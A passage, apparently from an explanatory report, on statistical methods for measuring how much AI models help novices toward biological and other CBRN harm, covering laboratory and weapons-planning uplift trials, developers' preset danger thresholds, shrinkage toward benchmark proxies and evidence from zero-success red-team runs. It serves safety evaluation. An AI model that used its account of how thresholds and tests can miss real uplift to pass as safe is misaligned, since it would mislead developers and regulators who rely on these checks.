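The average is 1.39. It has the least weight in the estimate for cell culture, where success rates near one half give the most information. The estimate for molecular cloning changes from a small disadvantage to a small advantage.

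The value of 0.3 for τ is an assumption, because five tasks are too few to estimate it well. Fay and Herriot's method would estimate τ as zero, because the squared gaps from the average, each divided by its variance, add up to 2.3, while chance alone would produce about 4. All five tasks would then get the same odds ratio of 1.40. That would be overconfident, since a model could easily help more with some tasks than others without five noisy results showing it. A Bayesian analysis avoids this by averaging over many plausible values of τ, but with so few tasks, the answer depends partly on the prior. Adding the Los Alamos first attempts as a sixth task would raise the common odds ratio only from 1.40 to 1.44.

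Participants' skill needs its own term in the statistical model because the same people did all the tasks. If success on one task were unrelated to success on the others, about 2 percent of the model group and 1 percent of the internet group would have completed the core sequence. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because able people tended to succeed repeatedly and partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. Hong and colleagues compared statistical models by how well they predicted held-out results. Adding participants' skill improved the score by more than 50 points, while pooling the tasks improved it by about 2, so there is little reason, on these data, to prefer pooled effects to separate ones.

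### From 0.79 to 1.42

For the core sequence, the raw risk ratio was 0.79, and the hierarchical model's estimate is 1.32. If the model and its priors are right, the true ratio has a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.69 and 2.35 (the 95 percent credible interval). The model's estimate is higher because it also uses results from people who completed only some of the tasks, and the group with AI access did better on four of the five tasks.

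On a logarithmic scale, the new interval is about half as wide as the raw one. Achieving that precision without pooling would have taken roughly four times as many participants. The gain is real if the assumptions hold, but it doesn't come from any new observations of people completing the sequence.

The abstract reports a different figure, 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which predicts the effect for new participants attempting a new task of the same general kind. The predicted probability that models would help at all is 85.5 percent, and Hong and colleagues interpret the upper limit as probably ruling out more than a 2.6-fold improvement. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the worst, but the ratio they expected, 40 to 30 percent, or 1.33, almost matches the pooled estimate for the core sequence.

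Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Their other Bayesian models gave broadly similar overall effects but differed on individual tasks. Applying the estimate to a new task also requires that the task resemble the five in the trial. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger effect in one task than in another.

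Molecular cloning may violate this assumption. Participants usually got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but cloning also required the models to analyse DNA sequences, which they often got wrong. An analyst who knew that in advance would have reason to expect a smaller effect for cloning. The pooled estimate would then overstate the models' benefit for cloning and possibly understate it for cell culture. The analyst could add a term for tasks that need sequence analysis, but with only one such task, they couldn't separate that term from the task's own deviation.

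Joint estimation has done better with more tasks. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) compared pairs of classifiers across many data sets. Analysing the data sets together gave a lower estimation error than the usual practice of averaging the results on each one separately.

HiBayES, a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, applies hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations. Evaluation data are often nested, with repeated runs of each task and several tasks in each subject area. When a task is too expensive to run more than a few times, HiBayES also uses results from related tasks to estimate performance on it, and gives an uncertainty interval that reflects the small number of runs.

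An evaluator could in principle put human and automated attempts into one such model, with a term for the difference between them, the proxy bias, which could vary from task to task. Estimating how much it varies requires several tasks that both people and software have attempted. The laboratory trial has none, because answering a benchmark question about growing cells is a different task from keeping cells alive.

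### Why the benchmarks misled

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to novices. Experts write the questions in technical language, and an expert reading the answer can spot a mistake or ask a better follow-up question, which a novice often can't do. The second is that some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the model group was less confident in week eight than in week two that models were helping.

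Alternatively, the participants may have used capable models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. METR notes that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. However, people who used models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This counts against the idea that more use would have been enough, though the heaviest users may have been those who were struggling most.

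Both explanations can be true, and a later analysis found a more specific problem. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues used laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts to reconstruct what the model group had done in the cloning task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right components from a list, which is a purely computational problem. The original analysis credited 56 people with requesting the right ones, but many of them had also requested wrong components and then used those. In their final attempts, only 29 people used both the right components and a suitable method.

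Twelve people succeeded, which is 21 percent of 56 but 41 percent of 29, so manual skill was a smaller obstacle than the original count suggested. If a better model had helped all 60 people who requested materials choose correctly, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, the whole group's success rate would have been about 32 percent instead of 16. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been better in the laboratory. The internet group, which had no model, did about equally well at cloning, so bad advice from the models may explain why they gave no advantage there.

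Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also doubt that inexperience offers much protection, arguing in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks. But few in either group completed the harder tasks, and the trial supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

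### How the bias could change with newer models

The explanations have different implications for a developer who wants to use the 2025 results to correct a newer model's benchmark score. Suppose a benchmark score of 0.42 corresponded to a success rate of 5 percent, a bias of 37 percentage points. If a newer model scores 0.60, subtracting the old bias gives a predicted success rate of 23 percent.

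If manual skill is the main obstacle, the newer model may know more without helping novices much. If their success rate stays at 5 percent, the bias grows to 55 points and the corrected estimate is 18 points too high. But the success rate could rise faster than the score if the main obstacles were wrong advice and unskilled use. At a success rate of 40 percent, the bias shrinks to 20 points and the corrected estimate is 17 points too low. The underestimate is more dangerous because it hides an increase in capability.

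There is some evidence for a smaller bias. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models, besides avoiding several of the old mistakes, cope much better with poorly written prompts. Novices write many such prompts, while benchmark questions are usually clear, so this improvement would help novices more than it would raise benchmark scores. The success rate could also rise without a new model, as people get better at using existing ones.

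Benchmark scores near their maximum are another problem, because an average that can barely rise cannot track further improvement in what novices achieve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks. A developer might get a better proxy by using only the difficult tasks, although the 2025 correction would not apply to the new score.

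Proxies can also be made more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. Such data include failed experiments and ambiguous images, which the charts selected for scientific papers may leave out. Using raw data should reduce the part of the bias caused by unrealistically tidy questions, but the benchmark can't measure whether a novice would take the right photograph, ask about it or follow the advice.

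Only new human trials can show which way the bias has moved. METR proposes running them about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use between trials. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. The main constraint is the shortage of people able to run the trials. The proposal assumes that a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once the model's weights are public.

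After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7 percent of the model group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. A repeat of the same size could not confirm a rise from 5 to 7 percent, because the standard error of the change would be almost 4 points, but it would probably detect a rise to 25 percent.

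## Weapons-planning trials and preset danger thresholds

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to turn an estimated uplift into a yes-or-no answer, usually by comparing it with a threshold chosen in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Amazon study built around such thresholds. People with little training wrote plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack, with or without a model, and experts graded the plans. The study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Shrinkage works badly when one result is high and several are low, as they are here, and the high radiological result is the one that matters for the release decision.

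### Amazon's three groups

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered. Participants needed some relevant coursework but could not have a degree in the subject. The nuclear domain had no minimum. There were three groups:

- the control group planned for one day with an ordinary search engine;
- the treatment group planned for one day with the model;
- the crossover group planned for one day with the search engine, then revised their plans on a second day with the model.

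This design measures two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift compares the treatment group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. "Revisionist" uplift compares the crossover group's revised plans with their own first drafts. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the revisionist comparison can't separate the model's effect from that of a second day's work, which would probably have improved many plans anyway.

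Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorism or security scored each plan on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Plans with widely differing scores went to extra graders.

An increase on a measure counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant at the 5 percent level and at least a tenth of the measure's range. Both conditions applied to generative and revisionist uplift. The significance test used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons to limit the chance of any false positive.

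| Domain | Crossover | Control | Treatment | Expert-level ratings | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | 26% | No |

The groups add up to 531, although the paper's text gives 527.

### Screening signals and confirmed uplift

The expert-level ratings measure how often graders judged the model's instruction at least as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Gupta and colleagues set the threshold at 10 percent, and all four domains exceeded it. But this measure has no control group. A model can explain a subject expertly without helping people write better plans than they could with a search engine, as apparently happened in three domains. The researchers therefore treat these ratings as a screening signal that justifies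 further work, and use the term "material uplift" only for differences between groups.

Another criterion compares the experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with the record of real plots. The radiological plans met this criterion. Three of 42 known radiological plots, or 7 percent, led to the use of a weapon, and a sample that small is compatible with a long-run rate between about 1.5 and 19.5 percent. The experts' average estimate was above the top of that range, but they were judging written plans that nobody carried out.

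Amazon then added training data aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The follow-up alone doesn't show how much these changes helped, because a domain chosen for its high score would tend to score lower on a retest even if nothing had changed.

The negative results need similar care. In the chemical domain, the generative comparison has a standard error of about 0.18 standard deviations of the plan scores. If the model raised scores by half a standard deviation, an ordinary 5 percent test would detect the increase about 79 percent of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 measures, this falls to about 39 percent, and also requiring a revisionist effect lowers it further. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks. They recommend reporting results with and without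 the correction, and aiming for a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They would also require developers to support any claim that a model is safe by showing that its uplift lies within preset limits, which a non-significant difference doesn't establish.

### Anthropic's trials with 8 to 10 people per group

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used much smaller trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Anthropic described the trial in the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte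 graded the plans.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The control group scored an average of 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Uplift was therefore 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Both were below 2.8, but Anthropic considered Opus 4 too close to that threshold to rule out the danger and released it with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

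The small samples support that caution. Anthropic reports the control and Opus 4 averages with a spread of plus or minus 13 points each. If these figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a 95 percent interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, it runs from about 0.8 to 7.6. Both intervals include 2.8, and the wider one also includes 5.

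Anthropic also distinguishes "rule-out" evaluations, where a low score shows that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" evaluations, which show that it has crossed one. Most of its tests are rule-out evaluations. Rule-in evaluations are harder to run because they usually need human trials.

More recent system cards rely less on estimates of novice uplift. According to the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic conservatively treats the model as able to help people with basic training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and applies safeguards accordingly. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. The remaining question is whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

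The human evidence on that question comes from small panels. Two of three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, apparently 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the third gave it 0. Their average would be 2, with a standard error of 1. In a separate exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours on a defensive problem. Specialists did slightly better than generalists, but the graders couldn't reliably distinguish their work. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not measure uplift because every team used it.

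Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the model's system card as reporting two scenarios with 16 participants each, in which no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. The 2025 trial set such a number before it began.

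### Four domains, one alarming result

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs human trials in four domains. The measured uplifts, in standard errors, are 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 2.5. The developer will add safeguards in any domain where the measured uplift exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the usual cut-off for significance. An automated evaluation gives zero uplift in all four domains.

Green and Strawderman's rule uses the sum of the squared gaps between the human and automated results:

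0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 6.25 = 6.39

With four domains, K − 2 is 2, so each human result is multiplied by 1 − 2/6.39, or about 0.69. The 2.5 becomes 1.7, which is below the cut-off, so the developer adds no safeguards.

If the four measured values were also the true ones, the rule would still lower the expected total squared error by 15 percent, from 4 to 3.4. (This ignores the cap on the weight, which rarely applies here.) But the improvement comes entirely from the three harmless domains, where the error falls by about a third. In the fourth domain, the only one that affects a decision, the expected squared error rises by 45 percent, and the chance that the estimate crosses the cut-off falls from 71 to about 49 percent.

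Multiplying a result by a fixed factor of 0.69 also reduces its noise, so the cut-off should fall from 1.96 to 1.35. The shrunken result of 1.7 would then pass, but every decision would be the same as without shrinkage.

### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

Mean squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a model that helps a malicious actor cross a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm.

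False alarms also do harm. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, but it wanted medical researchers to be able to use the model. In August 2026 it narrowed the model's biology filters. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, this cut blocks by about 85 percent but left dual-use work such as virology off limits.

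Suppose a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm. Expected loss is lowest if the developer acts whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + R). If R is 10, this cutoff is about 9 percent. If the estimate's error is also normally distributed and the developer has no other information, it should act once the estimate is within 1.34 standard errors of the threshold.

Applying this to Anthropic's 2025 trial, on a logarithmic scale and with the narrower interval, lowers the threshold from 2.8 to about 2.2. Opus 4, with an uplift of 2.53, would then need safeguards, and Sonnet 4, with 1.70, would not, which matches Anthropic's decisions. With the wider interval, both models would need safeguards.

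Penalizing underestimates more than overestimates also changes the best weight for the proxy. The table uses the earlier trial of 40 attempts and 2,000 automated runs, but multiplies the squared error of an underestimate by ten. The last column gives the expected loss at the new best weight as a percentage of the loss from using the human trial alone.

| Proxy bias | Best weight, equal costs | Best weight, unequal costs | Loss relative to human trial |
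|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 18% |
| +0.05 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 9% |
| −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 78% |
| −0.10 | 0.24 | 0 | 100% |

With these unequal penalties, a proxy that understates the rate by more than about 9 points should get no weight. A proxy that overstates it by 10 points is more useful than one that understates it by 5.

The table is most relevant to an evaluator who knows the likely direction of the bias but not its size. In the laboratory trial, the available benchmarks would have been far too high as proxies, but that is the safer direction for an error. In the four-domain example, the proxy was too low in the one domain that mattered.

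### Outside data and false positives

Medical statisticians have argued for years about whether outside data can make a small trial better at detecting an effect. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves that it usually cannot if the trial must strictly control false positives. In the paper's example, doctors give a cancer drug to 40 children to test whether more than 20 percent respond. They conclude that the response rate is above 20 percent if at least 13 children respond, which gives a false-positive rate of 4.3 percent. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded.

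Several methods of borrowing from the adult results lower the requirement to 12 responses, and others lower it to 11. The table shows the resulting error rates.

| Responses required | False positives if the true rate is 20% | Chance of detecting a true rate of 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4% | 69% |
| 12 | 9% | 80% |
| 11 | 16% | 88% |

Borrowing makes a real effect easier to detect, but so would lowering the requirement without using the adults' data. If the statistician tightens the borrowing method until false positives are back below 5 percent, the requirement returns to 13 and the advantage disappears.

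The proof relies on the adult results being known before the children's trial starts. Any borrowing method then amounts to a list of the response counts that will lead to a positive verdict. Statisticians have long known that, for this kind of problem, no list with the same false-positive rate detects a real effect more often than a cutoff of "this many or more". Such a test is called uniformly most powerful. The result also covers methods that borrow less when the two sources disagree, because with the adult results fixed, the disagreement depends only on the children's results.

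In an ordinary uplift trial, a false positive is a false alarm, so strict control of false positives limits the less serious error. An evaluator can reverse the test by assuming that the model is dangerous until the trial shows otherwise. A false positive then means clearing a dangerous model, which a cautious regulator would want to keep rare. The theorem still applies where a most powerful test exists, so reassuring automated results can't make it easier to clear a safe model without also making it easier to clear a dangerous one.

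### The case for discounted borrowing

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues would still allow borrowing. Where the outside data are trustworthy, they would give up strict error control and choose the error rates according to how serious each error is. Strict control limits errors even at true rates that the evidence may already have made implausible. If the outside data are right about the case at hand, borrowing makes the decision more likely to be correct.

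*Bayesian methods* describes a planned trial of a sepsis treatment whose analysis uses favourable results from an earlier trial. The researchers accept that this analysis has more than a 5 percent chance of declaring a useless treatment beneficial, and say that a stricter threshold would remove the reason for using the earlier results. US drug regulators seem willing to discuss such trade-offs. *FDA’s Bayesian Guidance*, by the trial-design company Cytel, says that under the agency's January 2026 draft guidance, developers are not always expected to calibrate a Bayesian analysis to a false-positive rate.

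Other statisticians limit the damage by giving the outside data less weight. In an example from Berry Consultants' *The use of synthetic or external data in clinical trials*, replacing the whole control group with outside patients halves the size of a trial, but false positives exceed 10 percent once the outside patients' success rate is 4 points too low. Keeping some controls and giving each outside patient half the weight of a current one reduces the number of patients by only a quarter, but the trial can then tolerate an error of 8 or 9 points. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, tie the permitted increase in false positives to how far the two sources disagree.

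Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, recommend comparing tests with and without borrowing at the same false-positive rate, which makes these proposals easier to judge. In the children's trial, a borrowing method that requires 12 responses should be compared with a test that simply requires 12, and the two are identical. A developer who says that automated runs make a human trial more sensitive could report the same comparison.

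With several domains, the theorem is less restrictive. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) considers trials that test one drug in several diseases. No single test is best against every pattern of effects, so borrowing between diseases can help detect the patterns that researchers consider most relevant. This works well if the drug is likely to help in most of the diseases or none. Amazon's study found uplift in one of four domains, and a method designed for similar effects across domains would be poor at detecting such a pattern. The basket-trial paper also warns that most borrowing methods were not designed to control false positives.

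### Protecting the result that decides

A developer who still wants to use shrinkage can limit how far it moves the result in each domain, as Efron and Morris did for batting averages. In the four-domain example, a limit of half a standard error would keep the fourth result at 2.0, just above the cut-off. With this limit, no proxy could cancel an alarm from a human result of 2.46 or higher. The developer can publish that number before the trial, and an outsider can check it afterwards.

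Another option is to borrow only in the cautious direction. The estimate moves toward the proxy when the proxy is higher than the human result, and otherwise stays where it is:

h + w × (a − h, or zero if a is below h)

Borrowing only upward never lowers the human result, so it can't cause a miss that the human trial alone would have avoided. However, it improves accuracy less than borrowing in both directions and produces more false alarms. If the proxy is exactly right and its weight is 0.55, the mean squared error is 60 percent of the human-only figure, compared with 20 percent for two-way borrowing.

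Benchmarks that are much too high would do more harm. In the laboratory trial, a proxy of 0.42 with this weight would raise the estimated success rate from 5 to 25 percent. One-way borrowing therefore also needs a limit on how far the proxy can move the estimate. A limit of one standard error would keep it below 8 percent. A developer who acts if either the raw or the combined result crosses the cut-off is running two tests. *Testing for Treatment Effect Twice Using Internal and External Controls* (2022) found in simulations that doing this without a correction can increase false positives. That may be acceptable when a false alarm is less serious than a missed danger, but the developer should report the false-positive rate.

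Researchers can also use the proxy to decide where to run human trials, without including it in the final estimate. *Flexible selection of a single treatment incorporating short‐term endpoint information* shows that drug researchers can use outside data to choose which treatment to continue testing without increasing false positives. Similarly, Vaccaro and colleagues would run a human trial when a forecast from benchmark scores exceeds a preset level. A biased proxy may then lead researchers to run a trial in the wrong domain, but it can't change that trial's result.

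Suppose a developer can recruit 480 people for trials in four domains, and the true uplift in one domain is 0.4 standard deviations. With 120 people in each domain, half of them using the model, a test at the 5 percent significance level has a 59 percent chance of detecting that uplift. If the proxy ranks that domain highest and the developer puts 240 people there, the chance rises to 87 percent. If the proxy ranks another domain highest, and the developer puts 240 people there and 80 in each of the rest, the chance falls to 43 percent. Keeping some participants in every domain means the trials may still detect the uplift when the proxy is wrong.

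Amazon's expert-level ratings could have helped choose domains for a larger trial, but they are a poor target for shrinkage. Using them to pick two domains would have selected chemical and radiological, including the one with confirmed uplift. But the ratings for those two were 69 and 68 percent, too close to identify which one had it.

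## Rare successes: when human testers see none

Most of the methods so far calculate the human trial's margin of error from its own success rate. This fails when nobody succeeds, which is a likely result for the rarest and most serious capabilities. After 30 failures in 30 attempts, the true rate could still be several percent, but the usual formula gives a variance of zero. A rule that relies on that formula then gives no weight to the automated results, even though this is when the human results are least informative.

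### No successes in 30 attempts

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If human testers see no successes in 30 attempts, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 9.5 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound, giving 10 percent here. A true rate of 5 percent would produce no successes in about one in five trials of this size, and a true rate of 2 percent would do so in more than half.

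The usual variance estimate, h(1 − h)/n, is zero when h is zero. This variance is the numerator of the plug-in weight, so the weight is also zero, whatever the automated success rate. The table assumes 2,000 automated runs with a success rate of 0.02. The last column treats that rate as if it came from 60 extra human attempts, a method explained below.

| Successes in 30 attempts | Human-only | Plug-in weight | Proxy counted as 60 attempts |
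|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 7.4% | 4.7% |

The plug-in rule lowers the estimate after a single success but never raises it after no successes. If the human and automated rates are both 2 percent, the plug-in estimates average 1.3 percent over many trials. Even with a perfect proxy, then, the rule underestimates the rate by about a third on average, and underestimation is the more dangerous error.

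A developer can repair the rule by computing the variance from a rate other than the observed zero. Using the automated rate of 2 percent gives that rate a weight of 0.61 and produces an estimate of 1.2 percent. Using the upper bound of 9.5 percent instead raises the weight to 0.87 and the estimate to 1.7 percent. Either choice is better than a variance of zero, but the weight then depends on an assumption about the rate the trial was supposed to measure.

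### Why no rule wins at every true rate

The James-Stein guarantee for three or more tasks does not apply here, because it requires normal errors and a count of successes in 30 attempts has only 31 possible values. In *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space* (1982), Gutmann showed that when the data can take only finitely many values, if no rule dominates the separate estimates when each task is considered alone, none dominates them when the tasks are combined. This holds even though the true success rate can be any number between 0 and 1.

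The case of no successes shows why it is hard for another rule to dominate the human-only rates. If the true rate is zero for every task, the human trial records only failures and its estimates have no error. Another rule can match this only if it also reports zero for every task after seeing only failures. A rule that borrows from a nonzero proxy at that point therefore does worse than the human-only rates when all the true rates are zero.

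For success counts, a short argument proves the full result. Suppose some rule is never worse than the human-only rates in total loss.

1. If every true rate is 0 or 1, the outcome is certain and the human-only error is zero. The rule must therefore agree with the human-only rates whenever each task has only failures or only successes.
2. Now let one task's rate, p, vary while the others stay at 0 or 1, and average the loss over p with weight 1/(p(1 − p)). For x successes in n attempts, where x is neither 0 nor n, the estimate with the lowest average loss is x/n. The rule can't have a higher average loss than the human-only rates, so it must give x/n as well.
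3. Repeat the calculation with two rates varying, then three, until all K vary. Each stage fixes the rule's answer for more outcomes. In the end the rule matches the human-only rates everywhere, so it never improves on them.

The argument works for any number of tasks, even if the number of attempts varies between tasks. Adding automated results doesn't help if their bias could take any value, as with a single rate. Green and Strawderman's guarantee therefore holds only approximately for success counts.

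McCormack and Hoff (2020), in *The Stein Effect for Fréchet Means*, prove an apparent exception that requires the analyst to know the average variance in advance. For measurements confined to a bounded range, such as 0 to 1, their shrinkage estimator then has a lower total error than the raw measurements for every target, given enough groups. In their extreme example, a variance of 1/4 on the range from 0 to 1 is possible only if half the results are 0 and half are 1, so anyone who knows the variance also knows the mean. In a human trial, the variance depends on the unknown success rates, and knowing that it was positive would already rule out the case in which every rate is zero.

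Gutmann's theorem removes a guarantee, but it does not justify reporting zero. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson point out in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that an estimator can be undominated and still useless. An estimator that always gives 2 percent, whatever the data, is undominated because no other estimator has zero error when the true rate is 2 percent. A developer still has to decide which true rates are plausible enough to matter.

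### Average gains over many tasks

Empirical Bayes methods often work well on success counts despite the theorem, because they aim to lower the average error across many tasks. In *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation of Mean Parameters in Family of Distributions*, Xie, Kou and Brown (2016) studied methods that shrink each observed rate toward a common value, and shrink it more when the sample is smaller. They chose the weights by minimising an unbiased estimate of the total error. As the number of groups grows, the resulting error becomes no higher than that of any other method of the same form.

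In one simulation, each group has about five attempts, and the true rates are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best rule of this kind adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group, which cuts the average squared error by about a third. But if a group's true rate is zero, five failures give an estimate of one in seven, or 14 percent, whereas the raw rate would be exactly right. Gutmann's theorem makes this loss at the extreme unavoidable.

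Having many groups also solves the zero-variance problem. The method estimates each group's variance as h(1 − h)/(n − 1), which is still zero when a group has no successes. Suppose 100 tasks each have 30 attempts and a true success rate of 2 percent. About 55 tasks will have no successes, so their estimated variance will be zero, and the estimates for the rest will be too high. These errors cancel on average, so the developer can still choose a sensible common weight.

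Xie and colleagues tested their methods on the 2005 baseball season, using each player's first-half batting average to predict his second-half average. Their best methods had about 41 percent of the error of the raw averages, while a standard empirical Bayes method, fitted by maximum likelihood, had 90 percent. They think the standard method did badly partly because it assumes that a player's ability is unrelated to how often he bats, but in this data the two were related. Evaluators could create the same problem by giving more attempts to tasks that are cheap and easy.

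In simulations of the new methods, about 100 groups were enough to make them competitive, but human trials of dangerous capabilities have covered perhaps four domains or ten tasks. If no task has any successes, a standard formula for the amount of shrinkage becomes zero divided by zero, so the developer has to choose the amount by judgment.

### Counting the proxy as extra attempts

The beta-binomial method makes that judgment explicit by treating the automated rate, a, as if it came from m additional human attempts. If x of the n real attempts succeed, the estimate is

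(x + ma)/(n + m)

With an automated success rate of 0.02 and m set to 60, the proxy contributes 1.2 successes and 58.8 failures. If all 30 human trials fail, the estimate is 1.2/90, or about 1.3 percent. The weight on the proxy is m/(n + m), where n is the number of human trials. Here it is two thirds, regardless of how many trials succeed.

This estimate has a lower expected squared error than the human-only rate if the true rate is between 0.4 and 9.6 percent. If the true rate is 2 percent, its error is a ninth of the human-only error. At 15 percent, its error is nearly twice the human-only error, so the method is a poor choice if novices might do much better than the automated runs.

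A developer who chooses the number 60 is making a judgment about the proxy's accuracy that does not come from the 2,000 runs. That choice gives the human rate a prior distribution (the range of values considered plausible before the trial) with a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. The developer is claiming that, before the trial, there was only a 5 percent chance that the human rate was above 5.6 percent. An outside evaluator can dispute that claim more easily than a weight of two thirds.

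A power prior is a more general version of the same idea. It raises the likelihood of the outside data to a power δ (delta) between 0 and 1, so each automated run counts as a fraction δ of a human attempt. With δ at 0.03, the 2,000 runs count as 60 attempts. The developer combines them with a starting prior, which describes which success rates are plausible without the proxy. The table assumes no successes in 30 human attempts and uses a uniform starting prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The true rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the upper limit.

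| Runs count as | δ | Estimate without a starting prior | Estimate with a uniform one | Upper limit with a uniform one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 attempts | 0 | 0% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| 10 attempts | 0.005 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 7.9% |
| 60 attempts | 0.03 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 5.4% |
| 300 attempts | 0.15 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 2,000 attempts | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Without a starting prior, trusting the proxy less makes the developer more confident that the rate is low. Counting the proxy as 60 attempts gives an upper limit of 3.7 percent, but counting it as only 10 gives 2.6 percent, because a prior with 0.2 successes in 10 attempts puts most of its probability very close to zero. With a uniform starting prior, the limit rises as trust in the proxy falls, as it should.

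The developer could choose δ from the data, but 30 failures are a poor guide. With the uniform starting prior, the chance of seeing no successes is 54 percent if the automated runs count in full and 3 percent if they don't count at all, so the result seems to favour full borrowing over none by about 17 to 1. With the same 30 failures, the plug-in rule gives the proxy no weight, while this method gives it almost full weight.

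Any proxy rate near zero fits a human trial with no successes. If all 2,000 automated runs had failed, the fit would be even better, and pooling them with the human attempts would cut the upper bound on the human success rate from 9.5 percent to 0.15 percent. Yet with a true human rate of 5 percent, about a fifth of such trials would still have no successes. A developer should therefore set δ before the trial and report the result for several values of δ.

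### How much evidence a clean result provides

Automated evaluations can also end without a single success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares an elevated harm rate, p, with an acceptable one, rp, where r is less than 1. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its chance at the acceptable rate:

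((1 − p)/(1 − rp))ⁿ

A ratio of 1 favours neither rate, and a lower ratio favours the acceptable one. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely would reduce the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to about 44 percent.

To reach a chosen likelihood ratio τ, the evaluation needs at least

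n = ln τ / ln((1 − p)/(1 − rp)), or roughly −ln τ/(p(1 − r))

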